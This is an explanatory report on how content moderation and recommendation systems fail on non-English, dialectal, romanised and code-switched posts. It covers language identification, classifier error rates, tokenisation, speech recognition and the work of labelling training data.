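# Language gaps in content moderation and recommendation: how systems fail non-English and code-switched speech

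## How platforms moderate and rank posts, and what goes wrong outside English

Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media platform removes, restricts or leaves alone. Recommendation means choosing which of the remaining posts each user sees, and in what order. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, and the video app TikTok use software for most of this work because users post far more than any staff could review. People write the rules, check some uncertain cases and decide some appeals.

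The software works best in English. In *Lost in Translation*, a report for the American digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) attributed this largely to data. The language models behind much of today's moderation learn from text, and English has several orders of magnitude more usable text than any other language. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) also includes the difficulty of moderating some languages and dialects among the company's risks to equality and non-discrimination.

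### One post, step by step

Suppose a cricket fan in Delhi posts, "Yaar, kal ke match mein humne unko maar dala, total slaughter." In English, this is "Mate, we killed them in yesterday's match, total slaughter", an ordinary boast. The fan is code-switching, which means using two or more languages (here Hindi and English) in one conversation, post or sentence. The Hindi is also romanised, meaning it is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script.

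The platform first needs to identify the post's language. Companies used to train a separate classifier for each language and type of harm, according to Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, but many now adapt one general multilingual model. Even with a single model, the platform needs a language label to find a reviewer who can read the post. Automatic language identification has little evidence to use here, because the post has only eleven words, all in Latin letters and three of them English. A tool that learned Hindi from pages in the Devanagari script might label the post English or an unrelated language, and that mistake would affect every later step.

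Next, a model called a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a given rule. According to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, automated systems check content before it goes up, using keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. A violence classifier that has seen few examples of romanised Hindi sports talk might give the cricket post 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it has little evidence that "slaughter" and "maar dala" (killed) are harmless in that context. The same shortage of examples can lead it to give a real threat in local slang only 0.05. Dialects, the regional or social varieties of a language, cause similar trouble even when a post doesn't mix languages. TIME quoted Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, as saying she would be "unsurprised" if safety systems built for American English missed violations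 in the United Kingdom.

A threshold is the score at which the platform takes a given action. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.95 for automatic removal and 0.70 for human review, the cricket post goes to a human reviewer. TikTok removes content automatically only at high confidence, mainly for clear-cut violations such as nudity, and sends other suspected violations to its safety teams. Meta's systems also estimate the probability of a violation, then either remove the post or select it for review, according to Meta's *Terms of Service Report* (2023). In January 2025 Meta began to require much higher confidence before most removals and to wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. That change would probably help the cricket fan, but it also leaves more harmful posts up until someone who understands them reports them.

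Meta sends uncertain posts to review teams with the right language and subject expertise (*How review teams work*, 2024). Meta (2022) gave the example of a Tagalog post, reported at night in the Philippines, that goes to a Tagalog speaker there or in another time zone. Nudity needs no language skill, so any reviewer can assess it. This system works badly for mixed-language posts, because if one lands in the English queue, the reviewer can read "match", "total" and "slaughter" but has to guess at the rest. Meta also ranks posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and likelihood of violation, so a threat with a wrongly low score may wait a long time or never enter the queue.

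Moderators sometimes review posts in languages they don't speak. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated for TikTok in Kenya and received videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He usually left a video up if nothing in the picture looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had reported it. One former moderator's recollection can't establish how common this practice was, but where it happens, a group of hostile users can get a harmless video removed by reporting it often enough. Software is also taking over part of the reviewers' job. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced half of human review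 requests.

If the reviewer removes the post, the fan can appeal. An appeal helps only if whoever decides it understands the post better than the first reviewer did. The user also has to take the trouble to file one. In the United States, between July and September 2023, Meta removed 2.1 million items for hate speech, received 344,400 appeals and restored 38,800 items. Those counts aren't broken down by language. *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026) proposes dividing the appeal success rate in a low-resource language by the rate in a language such as English. Mukherjee and Mathew concede that the ratio could look healthy even if many speakers don't know they can appeal.

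A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, decides whose feeds a post enters if it stays up. TikTok's terms list followed accounts, past activity, a video's popularity and language preference among the factors. TikTok also keeps some content out of its main For You feed without deleting it, and the author can see the reason and appeal only after switching on analytics in the app's settings. So a bad classifier score can make a harmless post lose its audience even when nobody removes it. A wrong language label could have a similar effect by sending the cricket post to people who scroll past because they can't read it. Pauline Onyango, a Kenyan creator in Chamisa's article, posted in Luo for months and reached almost no one. It is impossible to tell how much of that was due to the language without a comparable account in English or Swahili.

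Ranking also affects safety checks. TikTok may send videos with many views to moderators for a second review, but a hateful video that circulates within a small language community may never get enough views to qualify.

### Why a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data for training AI systems, regardless of how many people speak it. Amharic and Haitian Creole are standard examples. Nicholas and Bhatia call the difference between such languages and English the "resourcedness gap", and they measure it by the volume, quality and diversity of the data. The categories are loose. *Lost in Translation* classes Vietnamese as medium-resource, but Nicholas and Bhatia's later commentary lists it with Bengali and Farsi as a "lower-resource" language.

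Much of what people say and write never becomes training data, often because it is spoken, sent privately, or written in a script or spelling that collection tools discard. The text that developers can scrape from the web in a low-resource language is often poor. Nicholas and Bhatia describe machine-translated pages, text that software has labeled as the wrong language, and collections that cover few subjects (religious texts and Wikipedia make up much of the supply for some languages). Better data exists only if someone pays to find and scan texts and to train native speakers to label them.

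Few companies have a reason to pay for datasets in these languages. Once a good dataset is on the open web, every company can use it, so the one that funded it gains no advantage, which economists call a free-rider problem. The speakers may also live in countries where advertising earns little. University researchers face pressure to work on English because that work is easier to publish and get noticed. Of 5,290 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published between May 2022 and January 2023, 4,720 named no language in the abstract, which nearly always means English. Another 311 named English, and 27 named German, the next most common language.

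The industry uses multilingual models to get around the shortage. These models train on many languages at once and apply what they learn from one to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. In Nicholas and Bhatia's Turkish example, a model may never see *yağmur* (rain) and *şemsiye* (umbrella) in the same text, but it can still connect them if it links each word to its English counterpart. The method also carries over associations that don't fit. The Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be a homophobic insult, but a model that relies on English, where doves suggest peace, might not flag it.

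The authors present the Basque case as an illustration of what could happen, not as an error they found in a working system. They argue more broadly that such models can't perform equally well in every language, and that the hidden links between languages make failures hard to trace. They were writing about the models of 2023. Today's models are far more capable, and Meta now describes systems that adapt to regional slang and code words, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The argument about incentives has held up better. Mukherjee and Mathew, who both work in the industry, wrote in February 2026 that most platforms still invest where they have the most users.

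### Harmless speech removed, harmful speech left up

A false positive is a harmless post that the system treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful post that it treats as harmless. A platform can easily be both too strict and too lax in the same language. The table below gives invented counts for 10,000 posts in one language, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it |
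|---|---|---|
| **Harmful post** | 60 (correct) | 140 (false negatives) |
| **Harmless post** | 240 (false positives) | 9,560 (correct) |

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is 60 out of 300, or 20 percent, so four of every five flagged posts are harmless. Recall, the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, is 60 out of 200, or 30 percent, so the classifier misses 70 percent of harmful posts. In English, the same company might flag 160 of 200 harmful posts and only 40 harmless ones, for 80 percent on both measures.

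Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. The classifier in the table labels 96.2 percent of posts correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would get about 98 percent right. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A higher threshold would spare some of the 240 harmless posts but lose some of the 60 correct catches, while a lower one would catch more harmful posts but flag more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the platform needs a model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless posts in that language, or reviewers who can tell them apart.

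The best-known evidence that real platforms both flag harmless posts and miss harmful ones is the large set of internal Facebook documents that Haugen gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress in 2021. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story based on them, described anti-Muslim hate speech in India that moderators never flagged and harmless Arabic posts that were flagged as terrorism. One internal report put wrongful terrorism flags in Arabic at 77 percent. That makes sense only as a share of the posts flagged, a precision of 23 percent, since no platform could flag 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts.

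Culliford and Heath (2021) reported for Reuters, in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*, that in 2020 Facebook had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese or for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. According to a separate document, apparently from 2021, nobody acted on some anti-Muslim posts because of a "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers". The two languages together had more than 600 million speakers in India's 2011 census, according to a CNN story on KTVZ. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company had screened Hindi posts for hate speech since 2018 and Bengali posts since 2020, and had added classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021.

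A platform can truthfully say it covers a language and still leave large gaps. It needs a classifier for each rule in each language, so "we cover Hindi" may mean it has a Hindi classifier for hate speech but none for incitement. An existing classifier can also miss most of the posts it is meant to catch. Human review had similar gaps. Meta employees wrote that the Arabic reviewers included few or no speakers of Yemeni, Libyan and Gulf Arabic, even though a count of languages would have shown Arabic as covered. An internal presentation also found "a huge gap" in the process for reporting hate speech in local languages in Afghanistan. This weakness matters more now that Meta relies on user reports for less severe violations.

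According to a 2020 summary in the leaked documents, 84 percent of Facebook's work against misinformation went to the United States and 16 percent to the rest of the world (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). At the time, more than 90 percent of Facebook's monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada. The documents cover only one company, so they cannot show whether other platforms did better or worse, and Facebook has rebuilt much of its system since.

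### How many languages the platforms cover

The language catalogue Ethnologue lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Platforms work in a small fraction of them, and the language counts they report measure different things. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI systems for enforcement that work in "languages spoken by 98% of people online", compared with about 80 languages before. The table shows this alongside TikTok's latest filing and Facebook's position in 2021.

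| Company and date | What the figure describes | Languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Users' posts | More than 160 | Culliford and Heath |
| Facebook, 2021 | Menus and prompts | More than 110 | Culliford and Heath |
| Facebook, 2021 | Published rules | About half of those with menus | Culliford and Heath |
| Facebook, 2021 | Human review | More than 70 | Culliford and Heath |
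| Facebook, 2021 | AI detection of hate speech | More than 50 | Culliford and Heath |
| Meta, 2026 | New AI enforcement systems | Number not given ("98% of people online") | Meta |
| TikTok, late 2025 | Moderation | More than 70 | TikTok |
| TikTok, late 2025 | Community guidelines | More than 40 | TikTok |

TikTok names eight more languages in which it offers some product features, including Cebuano and Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, but it does not list any of them as guideline languages. The company disclosed this because California law requires platforms to list languages in which they offer features such as menus but no terms of service. Meta publishes translations of its *Community Standards* (2026) but tells readers to treat the US English text as the primary document because it is the most up to date.

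Meta's 98 percent is a share of people, not of languages. A few dozen large languages reach most of the internet's users, while thousands of small ones share the remainder. A Luo speaker who also knows English may fall within the 98 percent even if the system can't process Luo, and Meta does not explain how it counted people who speak several languages. Meta's earlier figures also call for caution. By 2023, as Nicholas and Bhatia noted, Meta was claiming that a multilingual model could detect harmful content in over 100 languages, but three years later it put its previous coverage at around 80. Perhaps the model could process over 100 languages but Meta enforced its rules in only about 80 of them. For human review, a Meta page from 2022 gives "over 50 languages", and an undated one gives "more than 80".

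The companies leave out information that would be more useful than these totals. TikTok declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover, according to Chamisa, who runs a company that builds moderation tools for those languages. In 2021 Facebook would not say in how many countries it lacked working hate-speech classifiers, or whether it required a minimum number of moderators for each language it offered. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that new systems will replace existing methods only after consistently outperforming them, but it gives no error rates by language. A system could outperform existing methods on average and still do worse in Amharic.

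Meta does publish data on precision, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes as global. A global figure can hide low precision in one language, as the invented counts from earlier show. Suppose the platform handles a million English posts and flags 20,000 of them, 16,000 correctly, for a precision of 80 percent. Adding the 10,000 posts in the other language, where precision is 20 percent, lowers combined precision only to 79.1 percent.

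## Identifying the language of a post

Language identification means automatically labelling the language of a text, word or recording. The best free tools are very accurate on clean, edited sentences but make many more mistakes on the short, informal and mixed-language text that people post on social media.

### How software recognises a language

The script is the easiest clue. Text in Hangul is almost certainly Korean, but many languages share the Latin, Arabic or Devanagari script, so a tool usually needs more evidence. It can look for common words. For example, a text containing "und" and "nicht" is probably German. Word lists fail when a post contains few listed words or when two languages share a spelling. The "mein" in the cricket fan's post is Hindi for "in", but it is also German for "my".

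Most tools identify a language from character n-grams, which are short sequences of letters such as "sch" or "ein". The software learns from sample texts which sequences are typical of each language, then scores a new text for each of those languages and picks the one with the highest score. To do this, fastText, the standard method for sorting large web collections, represents each word and n-gram as a list of numbers, adds the lists together and passes the total to a simple classifier (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, *OpenLID-v3*, 2026).

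Large language models can also identify languages, but they need far more computing power and aren't necessarily better. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with GlotLID, a fastText tool that supports about 2,000 languages. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5, but on a set of African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. GlotLID had an advantage because both its training data and the test data include a lot of Bible text. Newer language models may have narrowed the gap.

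### Why identification fails

A short comment may contain only one or two words that help a tool identify its language, far fewer than a long article. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than ten characters from their test because identifying the language of such short text made little sense.

The language of informal writing is hard to identify even when there is more text. The CommonLID test uses web text in 109 languages, which native speakers labelled. GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on this web text, counting only the languages it supports. The other seven tools scored between 43.5 and 79.3. The researchers used existing tools to find the texts, so the test probably excludes writing that no tool recognises, and real performance may be worse. On tweets, GlotLID scored 71.8 in *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025).

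Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, report a score of 85.8 for a newer tool on 58 of the CommonLID languages. Most of the difference from 68.6 probably comes from leaving out the harder languages, since a version of GlotLID scores 83.5 on the same 58.

A tool can also find nearly all the posts in a rare language but give that label mostly to posts in other languages. Benchmarks with similar numbers of sentences per language don't reveal this problem. Suppose 500 of a million posts are in a small language, and a tool finds 490 of them but also gives that label to 1 percent of the other posts, which is 9,995 posts. Fewer than 5 percent of the posts with the label are then in the language. Fedorova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a tool had a median F1 of 98 on benchmark data, but the collections it gathered from the web had a median precision of 5 percent.

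Some of those false matches aren't in any language the tool supports. Many tools have to choose from a fixed list of languages, so they give computer code, garbled characters and unsupported languages the closest label. In one large web collection, much of this material was labeled as Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Fedorova and colleagues added a "not a language" label to reduce the problem.

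Related languages are easy to confuse because they share so many words. Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian mostly understand one another, and one of the clearest differences is a vowel. "Milk", for example, is usually *mleko* in Serbian but *mlijeko* in the other two. An earlier version of OpenLID covered Serbian only in Cyrillic script, so it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. The new version covers both scripts, but in a test on Twitter it still recognised only 29 of 94 Serbian users who wrote in Latin letters.

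Even people disagree about how to label dialects. CommonLID annotators gave 2,043 lines two different labels, and in 1,218 of these both labels were kinds of Arabic. Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects into one label because the language identification tool kept confusing them. This avoids many errors, but a platform that relied on the tool couldn't tell which posts needed a Yemeni or Libyan reviewer.

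When a post is romanised, its script no longer helps identify its language. Hindi and Urdu are written in different scripts, but in Latin letters speakers of both write the word for "complete" as *sampoorn*, *sampuran* or *sumpoorn*. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of Indian languages on which earlier tools correctly labelled nearly 99 percent of native-script text but at most 80.4 percent of romanised text.

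Part of the trouble was that the training data came from software that converted native-script text into Latin letters. It spelled each word the same way every time, while people's spellings vary. The researchers, who work at Google, generated varied spellings instead, added some romanised text from the web and reached 92.2 percent with a small fastText model. However, most of the test sentences came from Wikipedia, and casual posts may well be harder to identify. Real romanised text is also scarce because developers often discard web text whose language a tool can't identify confidently, which leaves little of it for training the next tool.

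Some people disguise their writing. Surachanee Sriyai's *When AI Becomes Less Intelligent Beyond the English-speaking World*, published in Fulcrum, describes a Facebook post that mixed Thai, English and symbols to recruit an administrator for an illicit business. Thai readers could understand it easily, but a filter searching for Thai keywords would find nothing.

### What happens after a wrong label

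If a platform uses separate classifiers for different languages, labeling the cricket post English sends it to a classifier that recognizes only three of its words. If the post is instead labeled Maithili, a language of eastern India and Nepal, the platform may have no classifier for it, in which case nothing would check the text until a user reported the post. A single multilingual classifier avoids both problems, but the post could still be sent to the wrong reviewer.

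Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Quechua and related languages. One industry employee said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand, and that it often failed to find the right people because its language identification was poor. Other interviewees said that tools misidentified romanised posts as English, or confused posts mixing Tamil and English with posts mixing Kannada and English. Interviews can't show how often these errors happen. The published error rates come from openly available tools, and large platforms' internal tools may be better or worse.

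The damage also depends on which languages the tool confuses. A reviewer who works in Bosnian can read a Serbian post, but one who works in Kannada may not understand a post in Tamil.

### One label per post or one per word

Most tools give a whole post one label, which hides any second language. Ojo and colleagues tested whether the tools could identify both languages in a mixed sentence when allowed two guesses. The best result was 16 percent, for sentences in Basque and Spanish. For English and Hindi, the best result was 0.4 percent. The tools, which were trained to give a single answer, usually found one of the two languages.

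The alternative is to label every word. Hong and colleagues trained MixLID first on 123 million single-language examples, then on about 634,000 that mix languages. It labelled 93.2 percent of words and word pieces correctly across eleven language pairs, while three earlier tools scored between 33.6 and 71.6 percent. Without the mixed examples, MixLID scored 53.8 percent. The eleven pairs mostly combine English with a major language such as Spanish or Chinese, and none includes Hindi, Arabic or an African language, so the tool may do worse on much of the mixed text that platforms find difficult. *IndicTriMix* (2026) provides models and hand-labelled test sets for posts that mix three languages, using Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali.

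Labelling each word by language would let a platform look for a reviewer who reads both languages in a mixed post, but the right label isn't always clear. In romanised Hindi, "main" can mean "I" and "to" can mean "then", and only the surrounding words distinguish them from the English words. Borrowed words are even harder to label, and in Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, there may be no correct way to decide which words are English.

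Researchers can label which words are hateful as well as which language they belong to. Niederreiter and Gromann (2025), in *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, did this for German and English posts and for German rap lyrics that mix the two. Training a model on both languages helped it find mixed-language hate speech and newly coined words.

### The code-mixing index

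The code-mixing index measures how evenly a text is divided between languages:

100 × (1 − m/(n − u))

Here n is the number of tokens (in this case, words), u is the number that belong to no language, and m is the number in the most common language. Suppose a ten-word post has six Tamil words, three English words and one person's name. The name belongs to no language, so n − u is 9, and the index is 100 × (1 − 6/9), or 33.3. A text in one language scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores 50.

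The index ignores word order. Six Tamil words followed by three English ones contain one switch and score 33.3. Reordered, the same nine words could contain up to six switches and still score 33.3. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) found this kind of difference in 61 hours of speech from YouTube and podcasts. The Swahili and Luganda recordings both average about 26 on the index, but the Swahili clips average 10.3 switches and the Luganda clips 4.0. Length explains some of the gap, since the Swahili clips average about 22 seconds and the Luganda ones about 12.

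The index doesn't show which words come from which language either. A post with nine English words and one Tamil slur scores only 10, even though the slur determines whether the post breaks the rules.

### How tokenisation breaks up words

Before a language model classifies a post, software called a tokeniser splits the text into pieces. These pieces are also called tokens, but here they can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes. It merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text into one token, then repeats this many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while words in other languages stay split into several.

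*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports the number of tokens needed for 2,009 sentences in English and in the languages of India. The table gives the number of tokens per English token for the same content. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
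| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The Sarvam figures show that much of the disparity is avoidable. Where it remains, the model can take in less text. A classifier with GPT-4o's tokeniser and a 512-token limit would read about a fifth as much Odia as English, so it might miss the end of a long post or transcript.

Fragments can also obscure meaning, especially in languages that build long words from many parts. Shahid and colleagues give the example of the Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", which combines *rima* (speak), *nqa* (future) and *kuma* (emphasis). If a tokeniser cuts the word anywhere else, the classifier gets pieces that are meaningless on their own, and in a low-resource language there may be too few examples for the model to learn what they mean together. In Hindi and Marathi, Arimbur and colleagues found that at most 35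 percent of the cuts any tokeniser they tested made within words fell between meaningful parts. Reducing words to their roots, another common way of preparing text, causes similar errors. Existing tools often reduce a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a root that means "sprout", so the classifier misses it.

It is less clear how much tokenisation adds to a classifier's error rate. A Quechua specialist told Shahid and colleagues that a tokeniser designed around the language's grammar significantly improved results, but Arimbur and colleagues note that using fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a model better. Romanised South Asian text supports their point. GPT-4's tokeniser uses only about a quarter to a half as many tokens for it as for the same text in its native script, but *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a study of real messages in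 six Indian languages in which classification scores were 5 to 12 points lower for romanised text. Inconsistent spelling and a lack of training examples probably contribute to the errors too.

A tokeniser improved for native scripts can also remain less efficient on romanised text. The tokeniser in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses 2.3 tokens per Tamil word in Tamil script but 6.0 in Latin letters.

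### Turning speech into text

A text classifier can't check a video or voice chat until speech recognition software has transcribed it. Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Inserted words can push the rate above 100 percent.

Dialects cause many speech recognition errors even in a major language such as Arabic. Arabic systems can get fewer than 10 percent of words wrong, but mainly on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. For *Almieyar*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) recorded people describing pictures in 17 dialects, and the best of 12 systems got 34.9 percent of words wrong. The evidence on which dialects are hardest is mixed. *Bulbul* (2026) lists Sudanese among the two hardest, but the best system in the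 Almieyar test did better than its average on Sudanese and worst on Egyptian. Almieyar has only about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, so its overall error rate is more reliable than its ranking of dialects.

For low-resource languages, the choice of speech recognition system matters a lot. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports an error rate of 47.5 percent for the top-ranked system on Bambara, a major language of Mali, and 121 percent for Whisper-large-v3, a widely used open model from OpenAI.

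Word error rates vary most for code-switched speech. Ashungafac and colleagues tested five systems on 12 African languages, mostly mixed with English. The best, Sahara V2.5, averaged 35.9 percent, but it comes from Intron, where the researchers work. They also told every system the main language of each clip, which a platform would have to identify for itself. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested eleven systems on mixed English and Yoruba, and the best got 66.1 percent of words wrong. *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured an error rate of only 2.2 percent for mixed Spanish and English.

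| Speech tested | Lowest word error rate | A well-known system for comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Arabic dialects | 34.9% (GPT-4o-transcribe) | 49.5% (Whisper) | Ghahroodi and colleagues |
| 12 African languages, code-switched | 35.9% (Sahara V2.5) | 55.1% (Gemini 3.6) | Ashungafac and colleagues |
| Yoruba and English | 66.1% (Parakeet) | 71.2% (Whisper) | Okocha and Grant |
| Spanish and English | 2.2% (Scribe-v2) | 16.1% (Whisper) | Gupta and colleagues |

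The Spanish result shows that mixing languages doesn't by itself make speech recognition fail. However, Gupta and colleagues used workplace requests spoken by synthetic voices, which are much easier to transcribe than a real conversation on YouTube. The voices also came from ElevenLabs, the company that makes Scribe.

An overall error rate can hide which language the software failed on. In the Yoruba test, eight systems that produced reasonably faithful transcripts got between 33 and 46 percent of the English words wrong, but at least 96 percent of the Yoruba words. A classifier given those transcripts would almost certainly miss a threat in Yoruba. Better training can help. Sahara V2.5 had an overall error rate of 45.5 percent on different recordings that mix Yoruba and English.

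Some errors leave no trace in the transcript. In one Swahili clip, a speaker repeatedly says "plaster work" in English. Omnilingual, a Meta model that supports more than 1,600 languages, left the phrase out every time, and the resulting transcript looked like ordinary Swahili. If the missing words had been an insult, neither a classifier nor a reviewer working from the transcript could have detected it.

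A high error rate can also overstate how much meaning a transcript loses. Whisper often translated mixed speech instead of transcribing it, which gave it an error rate of 61.5 percent on German and English. But when Gupta and colleagues had a language model answer questions about the content, only 9.2 percent of the answers changed. A translated transcript might therefore still reveal a threat, though it could lose the exact slur that a classifier needs.

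## Collecting and labelling examples in dialects and Indigenous languages

A classifier learns to recognise harmful posts from examples that people have labelled. Whoever builds the training set has to find the posts, define harm, recruit people to apply the labels (annotators) and decide what to do when they disagree. Native speakers are the obvious choice for this work, but hiring them costs money and they can be hard to find. It is cheaper to machine-translate English posts that already have labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe, depend heavily on such translations. One of them, Qwen3Guard, covers 119 languages.

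### Finding posts to label

Harmful posts are rare, so annotators who read a random sample would spend most of their time on harmless ones. To find examples of sexism in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, used a language model to help select comments for annotation. They gathered 77,603 comments from 68 YouTube videos on subjects such as marriage, work and inheritance, and the model classified 16.8 percent of them as sexist. They took 41.9 percent of their sample from that group and the rest from comments the model had classified as harmless or unclear. Without the second group, the final 6,731 comments would contain only the kinds of sexism that the model could already recognise.

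A more common method is to search for slurs and other keywords. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) used it in *AfriHate* to collect tweets in fifteen African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic, Somali, Swahili, isiZulu, Nigerian Pidgin and Algerian Arabic. Native speakers supplied the keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. Most of the Hausa tweets were still harmless, partly because keywords change meaning by region. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For Hausa and several other languages, native speakers therefore read the tweets first and picked out those likely to be abusive.

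Machine-translating English datasets avoids the work of collecting and labelling new examples, but the translated posts are about whatever English speakers were discussing. A Tanzanian professor interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said that people used the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") to stir up hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. A translated English dataset would be very unlikely to contain either word used that way.

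The professor couldn't study the change properly because researchers had no access to the posts. Meta, X and Reddit have blocked automated collection and restricted access to their data, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts. At the time of the study, TikTok gave research access only to people in the United States and Europe. Interviewees who worked at platforms said they could get posts easily. Some outside researchers gave up studying online harm in their regions. Others copied posts by hand or asked WhatsApp users to donate messages, which produced small and inconsistent datasets.

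Translation tools can also use the wrong variety of a language. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate tended to use outdated forms of Sheng, a fast-changing mix of Swahili and English. Tanzanian researchers complained that it tended to use Kenyan Sheng instead of standard Tanzanian Swahili. These are good reasons to expect worse classifiers, but the interviews don't measure how much worse, and translation software has probably improved since.

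### Writing a definition of harm

The AfriHate annotators labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral. Hate attacks people for something such as their ethnicity or religion, while abuse can be a generic insult such as "your parents are idiots". The annotators also recorded the target of each hateful tweet. About 70 percent of the hateful tweets in Swahili attacked people over ethnicity, while about 77 percent of those in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, attacked them over politics. The difference is partly due to the keywords and accounts used to collect the tweets. But if a platform's definition of hate speech left out political affiliation, a classifier trained on that definition would miss most of what the Tigrinya speakers considered hateful.

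Definitions written in one country can leave out groups that people attack in another. In *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), Tamil users said that platforms left up caste-based harassment because their American policies didn't mention caste. Local knowledge also helps labellers recognise coded insults. A researcher told Shahid and colleagues about labelling Tamil posts with feminist activists and survivors of harassment, who knew that "shuttlecock" can be an insult aimed at Muslim women who wear burqas. They also recognised that "you are my sweetheart" can be part of a harassment campaign, though the researcher said male gig workers would mark it as harmless.

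A translated dataset keeps the judgements of its original annotators. A Swahili specialist in the same study said that Americans treat "fat" as an insult, but in Africa it can suggest beauty and wealth, and that Americans call a friend "dawg", which is disrespectful in Kenya. According to the specialist, Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool, applied American standards to both words. A developer who translated labelled American posts into Swahili would probably train a classifier to make the same mistakes.

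Even speakers of one language may need different definitions. TikTok moderators told Elswah and colleagues that Kenyan creators could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but moderators had to remove such videos from Tanzania. Companies use moderators' decisions to train their classifiers. Unless the training data records the country, the same Swahili sentence could appear in it with opposite labels.

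### Choosing annotators

Annotators for many Arabic datasets label whatever posts they receive, regardless of dialect. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, examined how this affects the labels. Their software scored each sentence from 0 (Modern Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal). They grouped the sentences into ten bands by score and calculated how often all the annotators agreed in each. In 8 of 12 sets of labels for tasks such as detecting hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, agreement clearly fell as sentences became more dialectal.

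Even when annotators agree, they may be wrong. If three people understand only "you insect" in a Moroccan comment, all three will probably label the comment offensive. In earlier research that Keleg and colleagues cite, annotators were more lenient towards possible hate speech in their own dialect. Outsiders may have mistaken harmless speech for hate, or native speakers may have excused real hate because it sounded familiar.

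Keleg and colleagues recommend having speakers of the dialect label strongly dialectal sentences and any Arabic speaker label the rest. This leaves fewer sentences for the scarce dialect speakers to label. Software can also identify the dialect of strongly dialectal sentences more easily, because they contain more of its features.

Recruiting native speakers takes careful screening. In their first trial, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some of the labels differed sharply from the rest. They then required annotators to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and live there. The final group had two men and one woman per dialect, all aged between 20 and 31. These criteria match annotators to dialects carefully, but three young people can't represent everyone's idea of sexism in Egypt.

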